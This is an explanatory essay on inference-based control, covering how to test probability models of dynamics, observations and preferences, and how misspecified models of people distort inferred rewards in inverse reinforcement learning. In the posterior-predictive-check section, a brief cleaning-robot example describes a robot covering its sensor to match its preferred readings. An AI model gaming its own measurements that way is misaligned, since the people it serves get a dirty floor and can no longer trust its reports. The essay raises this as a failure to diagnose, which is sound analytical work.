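Inference-based control may only move the specification problem, but there is a good argument that it makes mistakes easier to correct, which would be progress. Engineers can fit each part of a probability model to a different source of data. If the cleaning robot leaves the floor dirty, an engineer can check its model of the brush against any records of brushing, including records from robots with other goals. The model of the brush remains valid if the household later decides that it also wants quiet. Bayes' rule can also combine different kinds of evidence about one quantity, such as how people rate their floors and how they clean them.

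A probability model can also express uncertainty about the goal, which a single fixed reward cannot. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the household preferring thorough cleaning to quick cleaning, and a wrong choice has a loss of 1. Acting on its best guess has an expected loss of 0.4, so the robot should ask if the loss from asking is smaller than that. A robot with a fixed reward for thorough cleaning would never have a reason to ask.

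How much these advantages help depends on which part is wrong.

### Evidence for each factor

| Factor | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Records of what followed each action | Actions that nobody has tried |
| Observation model | Sensor readings alongside an independent look at the floor | Conditions that nobody has checked |
| Base policy | More examples of trusted people's behaviour | Situations those people never met, and whether the agent should copy them |
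| Reward or preference distribution | People's choices, ratings and answers | How these relate to what people want |
| Temperature | People's ratings of the agent's behaviour at several temperatures | Behaviour that people cannot judge |

People can also supply evidence about the dynamics. *RENEW* (2026) uses people's comparisons of short trajectories to make a learned world model more accurate, whereas most work uses such comparisons to learn a reward. A comparison is therefore evidence about the dynamics if people judged which trajectory was more realistic, and about the reward if they judged which had the better result.

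The observation model is harder to test because the robot never sees the true state. After cleaning, its sensor reads low 74% of the time. That fits either a floor that is clean 80% of the time and a sensor that is right 90% of the time, or a floor that is clean 74% of the time and a perfect sensor. A person can help distinguish these explanations by inspecting some of the floors, but more readings from the same sensor would not help.

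More examples of how trusted cleaners behave will improve a base policy that is meant to predict what they do. But if the base policy is meant to set the robot's default behaviour, a cleaner skipping the corners is not evidence that the robot should be allowed to skip them.

Temperature also appears in models of people, where it describes how noisy their choices are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time values A 1 unit more than B if their temperature is 1, and 0.5 units more if it is 0.5. They prefer A either way. But if A also uses electricity that costs 0.7 units, a robot choosing for them should pick A in the first case and B in the second.

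### A posterior predictive check

Engineers can test the parts of a model that make predictions with a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Suppose the robot brushes 20 patches of floor. The first 14 come clean, and the last 6, which are carpet, do not. The robot's model assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and starts with all values equally likely. After updating, its average estimate is 0.68. The check follows the general procedure in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025):

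1. Choose a feature of the data that the model might get wrong, such as how often the results switch between success and failure. Here they switch once.
2. Draw a chance of success at random from the posterior.
3. Simulate 20 attempts with that chance and count the switches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Find the share of simulations that are at least as extreme as the real data.

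The simulations average about 8 switches, and only 0.8% have one or none. The chance of success was probably not constant, so the engineer should look at what changed after the fourteenth patch. A similar check on the number of heads would reveal the error of the agent that became nearly certain a fair coin had a 0.6 chance of heads. Simulations from its posterior would average 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of only 49.

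The result of the check depends on which feature the engineer chooses. If the engineer had counted successes, the model would have passed, because the simulations average 13.6 and the real number was 14. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) treats a failed check as a strong sign of trouble but warns that a pass does not prove the posterior correct. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) notes that the check uses the same data to fit and test the model, which makes the model look better than it is. A failure also doesn't show whether the prior or the likelihood is wrong, because the simulations, as *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes, assume that both are true.

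Even a clear failure may not matter. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) gives no general rule for when to change the model, because that depends on the goals of the analysis. The designers of a robot that will only clean wooden floors could ignore the problem with carpet.

A posterior predictive check cannot test a preference distribution, because that distribution does not describe how the data arose. The check would measure only how fully the robot has got what it prefers. In the robot's case, the preferences give a low reading a probability of 0.9, so simulations of 20 runs average 18 low readings. A robot that cleans gets about 15, and only 4% of simulations have 15 or fewer. A robot that covers its sensor gets 20, as do 12% of simulations. By the usual 5% standard, the preferences would fail the check when the robot cleans and pass when it covers its sensor.

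### Learning preferences from experts

Testing a preference distribution requires data that depend on what people want, such as demonstrations. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang trained a neural network to predict what an expert would observe next, using 5,000 pairs of the expert's successive observations. The agent used these predictions as its preferences. It learned the dynamics separately, from its own experience and, in some runs, the expert's.

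In MountainCar, one of the tests, the car must first back away from its goal, as in Friston and colleagues' parking example. A hand-written preference for being near the goal discourages this, and agents with that preference learned little. The learned preferences worked much better because they included the expert's detour. On MountainCar they did about as well as copying the expert's actions, but on CartPole, a balancing task, they did worse. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple tasks and that training was unstable.

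The experiment shows that an agent can learn a goal by watching another agent pursue it competently. The experts were trained reinforcement learning agents from a public collection, so someone had already specified that goal as a reward.

The method also assumes that experts prefer whatever they usually experience. If a human cleaner cannot reach under the sofa, the robot will learn to prefer dust there. If the cleaner's floors end up clean 80% of the time, the robot will learn a preferred probability of 0.8 for clean floors, even though the cleaner wanted every floor clean. Avoiding these mistakes requires a model of how the cleaner's behaviour follows from preferences and abilities, but that model is another likelihood and can also be wrong.

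Observing a person's behavior may not reveal that the inferred reward is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard model of noisy but rational choice can perfectly explain any policy that gives every action some probability, using a reward that need not be the person's own. A posterior predictive check in a single environment would therefore pass whether or not the inferred reward was right.

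### When the model of the person is wrong

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out mathematically how wrong a learner's model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward goes wrong. Their learner has unlimited data but assumes the wrong rule for how a person's rewards lead to behaviour. It finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under that rule. Skalse and Abate ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

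If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, any departure from that assumption can make its conclusions wrong. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its long-term value, still identifies the best policies correctly if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it ranks all policies correctly only if nothing in the model except the temperature is wrong.

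For example, suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a person who chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with a temperature of 1 infers values of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, so it correctly puts A first. Now suppose a robot using these inferred values must choose between B and an attempt at A that will end in C 45% of the time. The attempt is worth 1.1 to the person, slightly more than B, but the robot chooses B because it values the attempt at 0.99 and B at 1.10.

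Nearly all natural models also lose both guarantees if the learner is wrong about the environment's dynamics or about the discount rate, which sets how much less future rewards count. Skalse and Abate find the discount rate result surprising because researchers often choose this rate somewhat arbitrarily. Small errors will presumably do less harm, but their proof requires an exact match. Wrong dynamics can thus lead the learner to infer the wrong reward, and correcting the dynamics later will not correct the stored reward unless the engineers kept the demonstrations and repeat the inference.

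Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any realistic model of people will contain some errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm from people's biases with the harm from modelling those biases wrongly. To know the true rewards, they simulated people with eight kinds of bias, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A learner used exact Bayesian inference to choose among 64 possible rewards in small random environments.

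Seven of the eight kinds of bias could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality when the learner knew the bias. In a driving simulation, for example, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four possible rewards, so the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved in two different ways, depending on the reward, and the learner gained 0.70 nats.

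The learner did much worse when it wrongly assumed that biased people were rational apart from some noise, and sometimes it would have done better to keep its prior. This loss was far larger than the differences between the biases. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one farther away, and the learner then infers that they place little value on the larger one. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. These results are encouraging, but real people have several biases at once and nobody knows their true rewards.

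A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they did not notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packets and high prices.

In their experiments, a simulated person demonstrated the best route they knew through a grid containing lava, while the robot was wrong about which routes they knew. The median loss was zero for every type of error, but one type had some extremely bad cases. In that type, the robot assumed the person knew a better route than they did and also left out some routes they did know. The average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot assumed a better route but left none out.

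In one of the bad cases, the person took a long route through lava because their only alternative was slightly worse. The robot assumed the person had rejected shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that they liked both long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst type of error less likely.

### People who are learning or not paying attention

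People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best, but it is not guaranteed to learn how much better that action is than the others. If it assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann rule with increasingly accurate estimates, it can learn the value of every action up to a constant. The second assumption is stronger, so an observer that relies on it needs some reason to think it true.

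Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who judge some comparisons more carefully than others. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. A's advantages are hard to notice, so people prefer A to each of the others only 60% of the time. C's faults are obvious, so people prefer B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right in every comparison, but the standard method of fitting one score to each answer ranks B above A.

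Xing tested whether a single score for each language model could explain votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The data contained 15,001 votes on 32 models. Only 0.8% of simulated datasets were as inconsistent with single scores as the real votes. A predictive check can therefore refute a model of preferences when that model also predicts people's choices. The evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and the inconsistency might come from pooling different voters and questions rather than from limited attention.

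Xing also proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and a default tendency to choose one option, whatever the prior and however many choices people make. Response times may help. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, response times carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while choices carried almost none.

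### Priors over priors

If designers are unsure which prior to use, they can assign probabilities to several priors and update those probabilities with data. Suppose 90% of households prefer thorough cleaning under one prior and 30% under another, and the designers give the two priors equal weight. For the first household, this is the same as using a single prior of 60%. But if that household prefers thorough cleaning, the weight of the first prior rises from 50% to 75%, and the robot's estimate of the probability that the second household does too rises from 60% to 75%. After many households, the designers' original weights will hardly matter.

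This works because each household provides evidence about the next, but it does not work for the assumptions that turn behaviour into evidence about preferences. If one model attributes someone's quick cleaning to preference and another attributes it to habit, and both predict it every time, no number of observations will change their relative probabilities. Designers could add a prior over these models, and another over that prior, but they would eventually have to stop and choose some numbers. All the levels would then combine into a single prior over the models, and observations still could not change its odds.

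In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommends keeping a full distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. A system that has learned people like a little of something can then remain uncertain about whether they would like a lot of it. But Dragan adds that systematically biased feedback will still lead to badly wrong inferences.

### A goal defined by a process

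In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Stuart Armstrong suggests a way to guarantee that the true goal is among the agent's hypotheses. Designers would specify a process that constructs the goal from observations of people, using normative assumptions about how each observation should change the result. The result would be the correct goal by definition, but the agent's hypotheses would still have to include every possible result.

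Suppose designers define a clean floor as whatever the household agrees to call clean after a week of discussion. The robot does not know what they will agree on, but it can consider every possible answer. Armstrong adds that designers do not have to foresee every future problem, as long as the process would identify a problem when it arose.

However, the designers must specify the process by deciding who takes part in the discussion, what they know and how to settle disagreements. If the designers let only the person who never cleans decide, the robot could learn the resulting goal perfectly and still leave a floor the others consider filthy.

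Abram Demski replied that it would probably be more robust to design the process without assuming the true goal is among the hypotheses, because a practical agent may be unable to consider a large enough set. Demski had not fully absorbed Armstrong's idea, though, and thought this opinion might change.

One advantage of Armstrong's approach is that people can often agree on a fair way to decide before they agree on the answer. They may also notice that a process gives bad results and want to change it. To allow this, designers would have to let people overrule the process, even though the approach defines its result as correct.
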